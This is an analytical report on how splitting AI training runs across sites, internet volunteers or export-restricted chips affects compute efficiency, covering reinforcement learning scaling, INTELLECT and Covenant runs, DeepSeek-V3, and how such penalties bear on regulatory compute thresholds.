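At the beginning of 2025, reinforcement learning made up a small share of training compute. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* (Palazzolo) reports that the tenfold figure for Grok came from xAI. A slide at the Grok 4 launch seemed to show that the model used as much reinforcement learning as pretraining, probably measured in chip time. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours in total, but this estimate rests partly on assumptions about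 how far xAI scaled up from Grok 3, so it can't confirm the split between reinforcement learning and pretraining.

The evidence from 2026 is thin, though some of it is stated confidently. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, write that the labs are focused on scaling compute for reinforcement learning, but they give no percentage. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post, reports that Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its coding model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the base model. The post presents this as typical of frontier labs, but one specialised coding model is weak evidence for that.

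Reinforcement learning's share of training also depends on whether it is measured in chip time or operations. To generate a token during reinforcement learning, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix has 1% to 10% for the latter. If the two phases take equal chip time and utilisation is the geometric mean of each range, reinforcement learning performs about 30% of the operations with the 5% to 20% range and 12% with the 1% to 10% range. For a frontier model in 2026, a share of 10% to 50% of the operations is defensible.

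### Training on attempts from an older model

A widely used method, GRPO, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

In synchronous training, the chips generate a batch of attempts, wait for the slowest one to finish, update the model and start again. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by giving the two jobs to different chips:

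1. The trainer, a group of chips with fast links, sends the model's current parameters (its weights) to the generators.
2. The generators produce several attempts at each task, and a program scores them.
3. The generators return the attempts and immediately start on new tasks with the weights they have.
4. When the trainer has a full batch, it updates the weights, often several times, while the generators keep working.
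5. The trainer sends out the new weights, and each generator switches to them when they arrive.

The trainer is therefore always learning from attempts by a slightly older model. Epoch AI puts the usual lag at 2 to 5 steps.

GRPO partly allows for the lag by comparing how likely each token is under the newer and older weights. If the older model gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the newer one gives it 0.30, the ratio is 1.5. A token from a successful attempt stops influencing the update once its ratio passes a limit, typically 1.2, which keeps old attempts from pushing the model too far.

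Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of coordinating generation and training on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 64 chips to generate and 16 to train. In the first, the generators finished a large batch with fixed weights, and the trainer then made eight updates from it. In the second, the generators switched to new weights as soon as the trainer produced them, even halfway through an attempt. Both had similar performance ceilings, but the second reached its ceiling with less compute because chips spent less time idle.

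### INTELLECT-2

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the first large run of this kind over the internet. Prime Intellect, the startup behind INTELLECT-1, started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. One central cluster did all the training, and volunteers' machines around the world generated the attempts.

For each step, the volunteers produced 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems, and the trainer made eight updates from them. Sending out the new weights (62 GB) took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbit/s. The volunteers sent back far less data, about 0.16 GB of text per batch, assuming 10,000 tokens per attempt and 4 bytes per token.

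The trainer used attempts that were two steps old, which left time to send the weights while the trainer and the generators kept working. In the run with shorter attempts, a full batch was ready about 22 minutes after the weights had arrived, and training on a batch also took about 22 minutes, so the trainer hardly had to wait. Jaghouar and colleagues report almost perfect overlap for the run with longer attempts too. But in that run a batch took 29 minutes to collect and 21 to train on, so the trainer should have been idle for over a quarter of the time unless the generators were working on several batches at once.

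Generation used about four times as much compute as training (the report gives 4.5 in one place and 4 in another). That is surprisingly high if it counts operations, because generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6. A ratio of 4.5 would therefore mean generating more than 13 tokens for every one used in training. Part of the explanation is that Prime Intellect discarded groups of attempts that were all correct or all incorrect. The ratio may also partly reflect the chips' capacity rather than the operations they performed.

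The finished model scored 78.8 on the 2024 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 76.6 for QwQ-32B. It gained only 0.1 points on the 2025 questions and lost 1.9 on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning that QwQ-32B had already had. The run shows that the communication works, but it doesn't give a compute multiplier because there was no centralised run to compare it with. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) reports that the successor model scored higher than the version that the Chinese company Z.ai had made from the same base model, but Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 centrally, so this comparison doesn't give a multiplier either.

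### How old the weights may be

Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested lags of up to four steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its rewards rose as fast as in synchronous training. Khatri and colleagues found that maximum lags of four and eight updates worked equally well. These results suggest that a modest lag barely slows learning.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* when generating with old weights does harm training. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters using plain GRPO and gave the generators new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates. They also varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Some runs collapsed, meaning that the rewards dropped suddenly and severely.

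| Updates between new weights | Highest learning rate that stayed stable | Lowest that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

(They tested the rate of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ only on the larger model.)

The results fit the rule that doubling the interval roughly halves the highest safe learning rate. A longer interval requires a lower rate to keep the model from moving too far before the generators next receive weights. If a developer is already at the limit and progress depends on the learning rate times the number of updates, doubling the interval could require up to twice as many updates. A developer well below the limit would lose little or nothing.

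A short test can end before the model collapses. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, with 32 updates between new weights, the model improved at first and collapsed only after 320 updates. At 10⁻⁶, it collapsed after 32 updates.

The limit differs between training setups, though. INTELLECT-2 trained on attempts that were 16 to 23 updates old, slightly older on average than those in the 32-update runs, and used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. In the tests by Song and colleagues, a lower rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ was enough to cause collapse at the 32-update interval. INTELLECT-2's rewards kept rising, but it used a different model and extra safeguards. One safeguard capped the probability ratio for unsuccessful attempts, which ordinary GRPO leaves unlimited. Even so, Jaghouar and colleagues found that training became less stable as models grew, and their preliminary runs eventually collapsed.

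Other experiments give conflicting results on how much lag is tolerable. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm tested on an 8-billion-parameter model when the trainer made 16 updates from each batch instead of 4. *BAPO* (2025) also found that training became less stable as the attempts got older. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) calls the usual limits overly conservative and reports that much older attempts remain useful if the training method deals with the unstable updates directly. These findings are compatible if the harm comes mainly from a few bad updates, but the last paper leaves larger models to future work. An estimate can treat a lag of up to about eight updates as nearly harmless, but anything much longer needs to be tested with the specific training method.

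### A blended penalty

Let r be the share of the centralised run's operations that goes to reinforcement learning. The compute multiplier for the whole model is then

m = (1 − r) × m for pretraining + r × m for reinforcement learning

For example, take half the compute for each phase, a multiplier of 4 for pretraining and 1.2 for reinforcement learning. The whole run needs

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.6

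times as much compute. All three inputs are illustrative. The 4 is close to the estimate for 34 small sites in the previous section, but nobody has measured the 1.2.

It is plausible if one site can do all the training and the others only generate. If sites are too small for that, the trainer has to be split across several of them. Khatri and colleagues used four chips for generation for every one used for training. At that ratio, about 7 of 34 sites would train and 27 would generate. Rahman's multiplier for pretraining with seven replicas is 1.7. It is still unknown whether replicas merge as well in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, and Jaghouar and colleagues leave that question to future work. The table uses both values.

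| Share of reinforcement learning (r) | Whole run, if its multiplier is 1.2 | Whole run, if its multiplier is 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| 25% | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 75% | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The estimate depends more on reinforcement learning's share of training than on its exact multiplier, and a large pretraining penalty still produces a large overall slowdown. With a pretraining multiplier of 20, as for Rahman's 620 sites, an even split between pretraining and reinforcement learning gives an overall multiplier of 10.6.

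The share of operations spent on each phase must come from the centralised run. In the first example, pretraining takes 77% of the constrained run's operations because it needs four times as many as in the centralised run. If we knew only that a constrained run had spent half its operations on each phase, we would have to divide the shares by the slowdown factors instead of multiplying, which gives an overall slowdown of 1/(0.5/4 + 0.5/1.2) = 1.8.

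Mixing chip time with operations causes a similar error. If the two phases take equal chip time and splitting the run doesn't change utilisation, the penalty in chip time is 2.6. But reinforcement learning then accounts for only 12% to 30% of the operations, so the penalty in operations is 3.1 to 3.7.

The blended figure also covers only the final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs accounted for 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest goes to experiments, and the penalty for splitting doesn't apply to those small enough to run at one site.

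### What still limits reinforcement learning

Sending out weights is slow for a large model. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 160 billion parameters is 320 GB, which takes 7 hours to send over a 100 Mbit/s connection. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had about 7,400 updates. If a developer sent new weights every eight updates in a run of that length, the transfers alone would take nine months. The developer could compress the weights or make fewer, larger updates, but would need evidence for each change that the model still learns as well.

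Memory limits the trainer more than the generators. A generator needs about 2 bytes per parameter, plus room for the text in progress, while the trainer needs about 16 bytes per parameter. A site could therefore generate attempts with a model several times larger than it could train.

A smaller model also reaches a lower maximum score with reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of held-out maths problems that a model solves as compute increases. The curve levels off at 61% for their 8-billion-parameter model and 71% for a much larger mixture-of-experts model. The smaller model gets 93% of its possible gain with four times the compute it needs to get half. If limited memory forces a developer to use a smaller model, more reinforcement learning can't make up the difference, and a compute multiplier no longer describes the loss.

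Even with fast links, long attempts can be out of date by the time they finish. Suppose the trainer updates the weights every 20 minutes and most attempts take 10 minutes, but one takes three hours. When it finishes, the weights that began it are nine updates old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes this lag from the lag that builds up while finished attempts wait for the trainer, and finds that allowing more lag slowed early learning. A shorter queue reduces only the second kind of lag. Khatri and colleagues cut off long attempts, which keeps training on schedule but wouldn't suit tasks that need hours.

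Adding generators produces more attempts at once but doesn't make any single attempt faster, because each token depends on the ones before it. Nesov points out in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that slow generation on older hardware leads to larger batches and fewer training steps in a few months. A developer limited to older chips may therefore run out of time before running out of computing capacity.

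Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds, since a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal. How much pretraining this takes is less clear than it once seemed, because *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning already works early in pretraining, at least on maths problems. But both INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 started from strong models that other companies had pretrained. Developers who do the same face only the penalty for reinforcement learning, while those who must first pretrain a new model also face the full pretraining penalty.

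## Checking the estimates against runs that were really constrained

The penalties estimated so far come from formulas, simulations and small experiments. Three kinds of real training run can test parts of them: runs over the internet, runs that companies split across data centres, and runs on chips that NVIDIA had weakened to comply with export controls. Most of these runs show how fast constrained training goes, but they provide much less evidence about lost learning, because very few can be compared with a run that trained the same model on the same data at one site.

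### INTELLECT-1

The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in October and November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 30 contributors on three continents, with up to 14 machines of eight H100s each. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, for a total of 6 × 10²² FLOP. The network merged its replicas of the model every 100 steps and sent their updates as 8-bit numbers.

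A round of 100 steps took 38 minutes everywhere, but the exchange afterwards took longer the further apart the machines were:

| Location of the machines | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | none | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

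Epoch AI rounds the exchange to 7 minutes, which gives 84%. Even the global figure of 36% is not far below the 38% to 43% that Dong and colleagues give for Llama 3.

An estimate of the exchange time from the slowest link's nominal bandwidth would have been too low by a factor of about 1.6. With 14 machines in a ring, each sends 149 billion bits. Links between the machines carried 0.5 to 4 Gbit/s, so even the slowest should have finished in five minutes. The global exchange took nearly eight, an effective speed of about 320 Mbit/s. Jaghouar and colleagues found that fast connections sometimes became slow for no apparent reason, and that their private network software slowed traffic between continents.

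The table also leaves out a larger loss. The run was about 80% complete at step 74,700, so it had roughly 93,000 steps, or 930 rounds. At 46 minutes each, those rounds would take 30 days, but the run took 42. If every round kept to the stated pace, the chips spent just under 60% of the calendar time computing, not 83%. All machines paused for 30 to 60 minutes when a new one joined, and the team once returned to a saved copy of the model after 4 of 12 machines dropped out together. These interruptions probably explain only a small part of the extra 12 days.

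### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI's Covenant-72B run was eight times as large. Training its 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. An average of 17 contributors, each with at least eight B200 chips, merged their replicas every 30 steps using SparseLoCo, which compressed each update 146-fold. *Covenant-72B* reports 20 minutes of computing for every 70 seconds of exchange, so the machines were computing 94.5% of the time.

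The 70 seconds don't fit the connection speeds in the same report, of at most 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 16 billion bits. Uploading it at 110 Mbit/s takes 143 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other contributors at 500 Mbit/s takes ten minutes. At these speeds the machines would compute for only 62% to 67% of the time, rather than 94.5%. The reported time would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make the links eight times faster. The 94.5% is therefore better evidence about connections of several Gbit/s than about household ones.

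With this compression, each contributor sends 146 times less data but has to receive a separate update from every other contributor, so downloads grow with the size of the network. For Rahman's 34 sites, with a model of 160 billion parameters and 100 Mbit/s connections, sending one compressed update would take six minutes, and receiving the other 33 would take over three hours. Averaging the updates on a server first would help less than it seems, because the average is much less sparse than any single update. Covenant-72B shows that 146-fold compression works with about 20 contributors, but not that hundreds of sites could exchange data as efficiently.

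The chips ran at 24% of the B200's 16-bit peak, so the 94.5% figure does not mean that they worked at nearly full speed. Each contributor processed about 393,000 tokens per step, and 30 such steps in 20 minutes come to about 530 trillion operations per second per chip. Such a percentage is not unusual for new chips, since the Beam report gives 21% for centralised training of a sparse model on B300s. Some of the shortfall may be time spent waiting, because the computing phase lasted a fixed 20 minutes.

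Letting anyone join also meant that some work was discarded, because a validator scored the updates and rejected those that looked poor or copied. On average, 24.4 contributors were active in a round but only 16.9 counted towards the model, so the network did about 1.4 times as much work as it used. A developer who controls every site wouldn't lose work this way.

### Are the models as good as their compute suggests?

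*Covenant-72B* compares six models on the same seven tests of knowledge and common sense. The table gives each model's average score and its training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Where it trained | Training compute | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 57.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | One cluster | 8 × 10²² FLOP | 61.3 |
| Consilience (40B) | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 49.0 |
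| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 69.6 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | One cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B did as well as K2 with slightly less compute, but splitting the run may still have made training less efficient. The joint formula of Charles and colleagues predicts that training with 17 replicas takes about 1.9 times as much compute, and better data could easily hide a difference of that size. At the rate of progress Rahman assumes, better training methods would make up for it in about seven months. Covenant-72B also finished its pretraining on a special mixture that included instructions, synthetic text, code and mathematics, which may have raised its scores.

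The versions that Covenant AI and others tuned for conversation support the same conclusion. Covenant's chat model scores 19 points higher than K2's on following instructions and 15 points lower on school mathematics. Gaps that large in both directions seem to come from differences in data and training recipes, and they would hide any effect of splitting the run. The developers also attribute the differences from K2 and Llama mainly to data and recipes.

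INTELLECT-1 looks weaker. It scores below Llama 2 7B, a model from the previous year trained with only 1.4 times as much compute. Prime Intellect also compared it with the original LLaMA-7B, which used about 30% less compute. INTELLECT-1 scored slightly higher on MMLU (37.5 against 35.1) but lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (72.3 against 78.2). More than half of INTELLECT-1's training text came from web pages selected for educational value, which would help more with MMLU's exam questions than with HellaSwag's everyday situations.

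Epoch AI is more positive about INTELLECT-1's quality, because it estimates that the model scores about the same on its capabilities index as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centralised model from about the same time with similar compute. This comparison is lenient, because a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs almost 7 trillion tokens, or more than 4,000 per parameter, to use 6 × 10²² FLOP. Overtraining a model this much is an inefficient use of compute, so a run with a better balance of parameters and tokens should score higher, but INTELLECT-1 scored only about the same.

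Consilience, from the startup Nous Research, did worst. It used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests, and its result on MMLU was no better than guessing. Its method for exchanging updates may explain the poor results, as may its data, which included many languages and a lot of code. The run was also still going, so the tested version may not have been the final one. Whatever the reason, its total compute would have been a poor guide to its abilities.

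### Comparisons with a centralised twin

Pluralis-8B, the 2026 run over volunteers' machines, is one of the few internet runs with a centralised reference run to compare it with. It used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than half of INTELLECT-1's total, and its loss stayed close to the reference throughout. In tests on smaller models, Avraham and colleagues found that training still worked when the machines' speeds differed by a factor of ten, and got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in merging. This gives some support to Rahman's assumption that slow or missing sites matter little.

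Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiments allow a rough test of the multiplier for eight replicas. The largest trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, or 3 × 10²² FLOP. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports average text scores of 70.1 for data parallelism and 69.8 for eight separate groups of chips, a drop of 0.3 points. A smaller data-parallel model trained with about a twentieth of the compute scored 60.1. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, a multiplier of 1.5 should have lowered the score by about 1.4 points, and a multiplier of 1.2 by about 0.6.

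The measured gap was 0.3 points, and it disappeared in one of the tests with simulated failures. The data-parallel scores varied by 0.4 points between tests. So the factor of 1.5 that Epoch AI uses for eight replicas looks too high for this method, while 1.1 or 1.2 remains plausible. The test doesn't measure performance with dozens of replicas, where other experiments found much larger losses.

An open project may soon provide a better reference for large runs. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a centralised run that will train a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The project is publishing its code, data recipe and training curves during the run, and has publicly predicted the model's score on a standard benchmark. Pretraining should end on 1 December 2026. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*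 (2026) gives the planned compute as about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five to six times that of Covenant-72B. Another developer could repeat the recipe across several sites and directly measure the penalty from splitting the run, although each full replica of the model would need around 8,600 GB of memory.

Covenant-72B appears to remain the largest documented training run over the internet, measured by compute. 0G Labs (2026) disputes this record in a press release, saying that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters over 1 Gbit/s connections in July 2025. Training compute also depends on the number of tokens, which the company does not give. The model would have needed about 750 billion tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute. In March 2026, the company said that it had begun to train the model again in public.

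### Runs across company data centres

Companies have split much larger runs. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings with data parallelism. If the buildings exchange gradients at every step, the model learns exactly as it would at one site, so the compute multiplier is 1 and the only possible penalty is time spent waiting. Kryś and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as a distributed run. The two examples show that developers can split a frontier run when they own fast links, but not how much time these developers lost.

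NVIDIA tested a longer distance in May 2025, with a model of 340 billion parameters and two data centres 1,000 km apart. The delay of 5 milliseconds hardly matters, but the links need high bandwidth because each site must send 5.4 trillion bits per step if the gradients are 16-bit numbers. With ten-second steps, limiting waiting to 5% of each step would take about 11,000 Gbit/s if none of the exchange overlapped with computing. If all of it overlapped, 540 Gbit/s would be enough. A short test can show that such an exchange works, but it can't measure how often the exchange would fail over months.

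Microsoft's plans are even less direct evidence about training runs. The company says it wants to join its large AI data centres into a network for training across distant regions, and its Fairwater site in Wisconsin is planned to draw several gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the Fairwater site in Atlanta could train at 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second, assuming 8-bit numbers and 30% utilisation. These capacity figures don't show that Microsoft or its customers have trained one model across the sites, or what the penalty for doing so would be.

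The best evidence for a run over slower links is a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four regions of the United States. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the links at 2 to 5 Gbit/s. At those speeds, ordinary data parallelism with eight groups of chips and 16-bit gradients would need 67 to 168 seconds for each exchange. According to the guide, the run used Decoupled DiLoCo, needed 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous training, and matched centralised training on standard benchmarks. The guide also gives a 20-fold speed-up, but this is relative to fully asynchronous training, in which machines update the model without waiting for each other, so it doesn't test the exchange-time formula.

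Google also tested whether distant chips are worth adding when they are available for only part of a run. It trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips and sometimes added more. With data parallelism, adding 25% or 50% more chips made the run slower, because exchanges took longer and bringing in the new chips took time. With Decoupled DiLoCo, using four times as many chips for half of the work cut the training time to 62%, and the scores stayed about the same. That is almost exactly the ideal saving, so the figure can't include much overhead.

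There is little public evidence of frontier runs spread over thousands of kilometres, but this doesn't mean they would be inefficient. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses for as long as they can get the power, because splitting a run adds engineering work and points of failure. The 96% utilisation between sites in its 10-gigawatt scenario is a calculation, and nobody has tested it in a run of that size.

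### DeepSeek-V3 and the H800

The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China under the American export rules of 2022. Its arithmetic is as fast as the H100's, but the links between chips in a server are less than half as fast, at 400 GB/s instead of 900. DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3 gives 2.664 million H800-hours for pretraining. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, each chip achieved

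3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP / (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion operations per second

This is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak and 86% of what Meta's H100s achieved in training Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison with Meta gives a penalty of about 1.2, but that may understate the penalty because DeepSeek did most of its calculations with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was 17%.

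The size of the penalty depends on which run serves as the baseline. NVIDIA's 2026 record for training the same model on GB300 chips would be 37% of the 8-bit peak, or 2.1 times DeepSeek's utilisation, but that was a short test on 256 chips with newer software and much faster links. Marin plans to use 11 racks of 72 GB200 chips for about three months, which comes to around 440 trillion operations per second per chip, or only 18% of the 16-bit peak. Measured against the 16-bit peak, DeepSeek's utilisation of its weakened chips was about twice what Marin expects from some of the best chips available. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore compatible with anything from almost no penalty to a factor of about 2.

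### How software hides a hardware penalty

DeepSeek designed both its software and its model around the slower links. Avraham and colleagues point out that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links, and relied on pipeline parallelism and on spreading the experts over 64 chips. It also limited how many servers each token could be sent to when routed to the experts.

These choices keep utilisation high, but they have drawbacks that utilisation doesn't measure. Engineers had to spend time on them. Restricting which experts a token can reach might also slightly lower the model's quality, which a measure of speed would miss. The same engineers might have got more out of unrestricted H100s, so measuring the effect of the hardware alone would require comparing the two chips after equal effort on each. Comparing DeepSeek's careful work on the H800 with average work on the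 H100 makes the penalty look too small.

Huawei's results show how much software can matter. In 2025 the company reported 30% utilisation for Pangu Ultra MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips, up from 18.9% with an earlier setup on about 4,000. Better software and a better division of the work raised the speed per chip by a factor of 1.6, which is more than the difference between DeepSeek and Meta. For a dense model with 135 billion parameters, Huawei reported over 50% utilisation on 8,192 chips.

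A chip with high utilisation can still be slow. One running at half of a low peak speed can do fewer operations per second than one running at a third of a high peak speed, so comparisons between Ascend and NVIDIA chips have to use achieved operations per second. The utilisation figures also come from the manufacturer, and they don't show how many failed runs or how much engineering came before them.

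### Many weak chips instead of a few strong ones

Huawei's runs show that thousands of weaker chips can train a large model together. The penalty depends on whether the chips have slower arithmetic, slower links, or both. Suppose three chips replace each H100, and each chip has a third of the H100's arithmetic speed but equally fast links. Together, the three chips match the H100's arithmetic speed and have three times its link bandwidth, so they may be easier to keep busy. This advantage disappears if their links are also a third as fast.

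Clusters with more chips fail more often. Meta's 16,384 H100s had an unexpected interruption every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 49,152 weaker chips would have one every hour. If each interruption stops the whole cluster for ten minutes, the share of time lost rises from about 5% to 16%. Developers can reduce this loss by restarting only the affected replica, but the larger cluster still needs more buildings, cables and probably electricity.

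Pluralis-8B, which ran mostly on consumer chips, is an extreme case of the same trade-off. But its efficiency of 63% reflects the combined effects of weaker chips, slow links and machines that joined and left during the run, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of weaker chips.

The number of chips limits training much more than their quality does. DeepSeek had 2,048 H800s, enough to pretrain its model in under two months. At the same speed per chip, that cluster would need more than 22 years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Grok 4. Faster links between the chips could at best have doubled the speed, reducing the time to about a decade.

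### How far the tests are from the frontier

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute, and no training run over the internet has used anywhere near the 2,353 replicas in Rahman's largest configuration.

The gap between internet runs and frontier runs might close in about five and a half years if both kept growing at their past rates. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the training compute of internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs grew fivefold a year.

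Recent growth has been slower. Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026, used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did 16 months earlier, in November 2024. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than at the frontier. If compute had grown 20-fold a year after INTELLECT-1, the largest internet run by July 2026 would have used around 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times as much as Covenant-72B. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that internet runs are catching up with the frontier.

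The networks may also be smaller than Epoch AI's figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that Covenant AI's network ran at an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. The batch sizes and round times in the Covenant report imply about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, which would make the network more than 4,000 times slower than the data centre. Epoch AI's number is close to the theoretical 8-bit peak of all the active machines, which may explain the difference.

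Jaghouar and colleagues are optimistic that suitable rewards could attract far more hardware. They point to Bitcoin, whose network grew from a few personal computers to over 10 gigawatts in 12 years. But Bitcoin machines hardly need to exchange data or hold anything in memory, so they can work well under conditions that would hamper an AI training network.

Epoch AI uses similar comparisons to estimate how large the networks could become. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. At that speed, a 100-day run would use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as the leading models of 2023. If an AI network attracted $30 billion, the value of Bitcoin's equipment, it could pay for a gigawatt site, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The world's stock of AI chips is much larger, at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Many are idle at times, but Epoch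 AI doubts that any one project could gather more than a fraction of them.

By this estimate, internet runs could still grow 50- to 5,000-fold. Epoch AI writes that this could sustain their rate of growth for three to six years, but growth of 20-fold a year would use it up in 16 months to just under three years. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, they would pass even the Bitcoin-sized run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in little more than a year.

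Epoch AI concludes that training runs spread over the internet are unlikely to catch up with frontier runs this decade, mainly because they will lack the hardware. The companies that own most of the hardware have little reason to join, since they can afford data centres that train more efficiently. Even a network with as many chips as a frontier developer would produce a worse model, because splitting the run reduces how much the model learns.

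## Using the estimates to set limits and verify agreements

A training run matters to a regulator if it exceeds the limit in a law or treaty, and the strictest proposed limit is hundreds of times below the compute used to train the largest models. How an efficiency penalty affects such a limit depends on whether the rule applies to models or to hardware.

### Current and proposed thresholds

Rules on models take effect once training compute passes a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", so its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Rahman, it requires transparency and incident reports, bans misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and carries penalties of up to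 $1 million.

Rules on hardware apply to a cluster of chips, however its owner uses it. In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters that had fast links and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, about as much as 100,000 H100s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the link speed as 100 Gbit/s. Rahman gives 300 Gbit/s for the order and the rule proposed to implement it together, so the proposed rule probably raised the figure. The order also required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

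The EU and Californian thresholds are law, but the next administration revoked the executive order in January 2025. Article 51(3) allows the EU threshold to be updated without a new act. Ansari also points out that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report.

Proposals for international agreements vary much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four give thresholds: the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the plans by Al Ramiah, Miotti and Aguirre. The last column of the table shows the calculated time one site just below the lowest hardware limit would need to reach a training limit, running at 40% of its 16-bit peak.

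| Rule or proposal | Training limit | Hardware limit | Time for one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP (extra duties) | none | |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP (extra duties) | none | |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP (reporting) | about 100,000 H100s (reporting) | 29 days |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP (monitoring), 10²⁴ (ban) | 16 H100s (monitoring) | 5 years to 10²⁴ |
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ FLOP (ban) | none given | |
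| Miotti | 10²⁵ FLOP (oversight), 10²⁷ (ban) | about 100 H100s (oversight), 10,000 (ban) | 8 years to 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP (oversight), 10²⁷ (ban) | about 1,000 H100s (oversight), 100,000 (ban) | 10 months to 10²⁵ |

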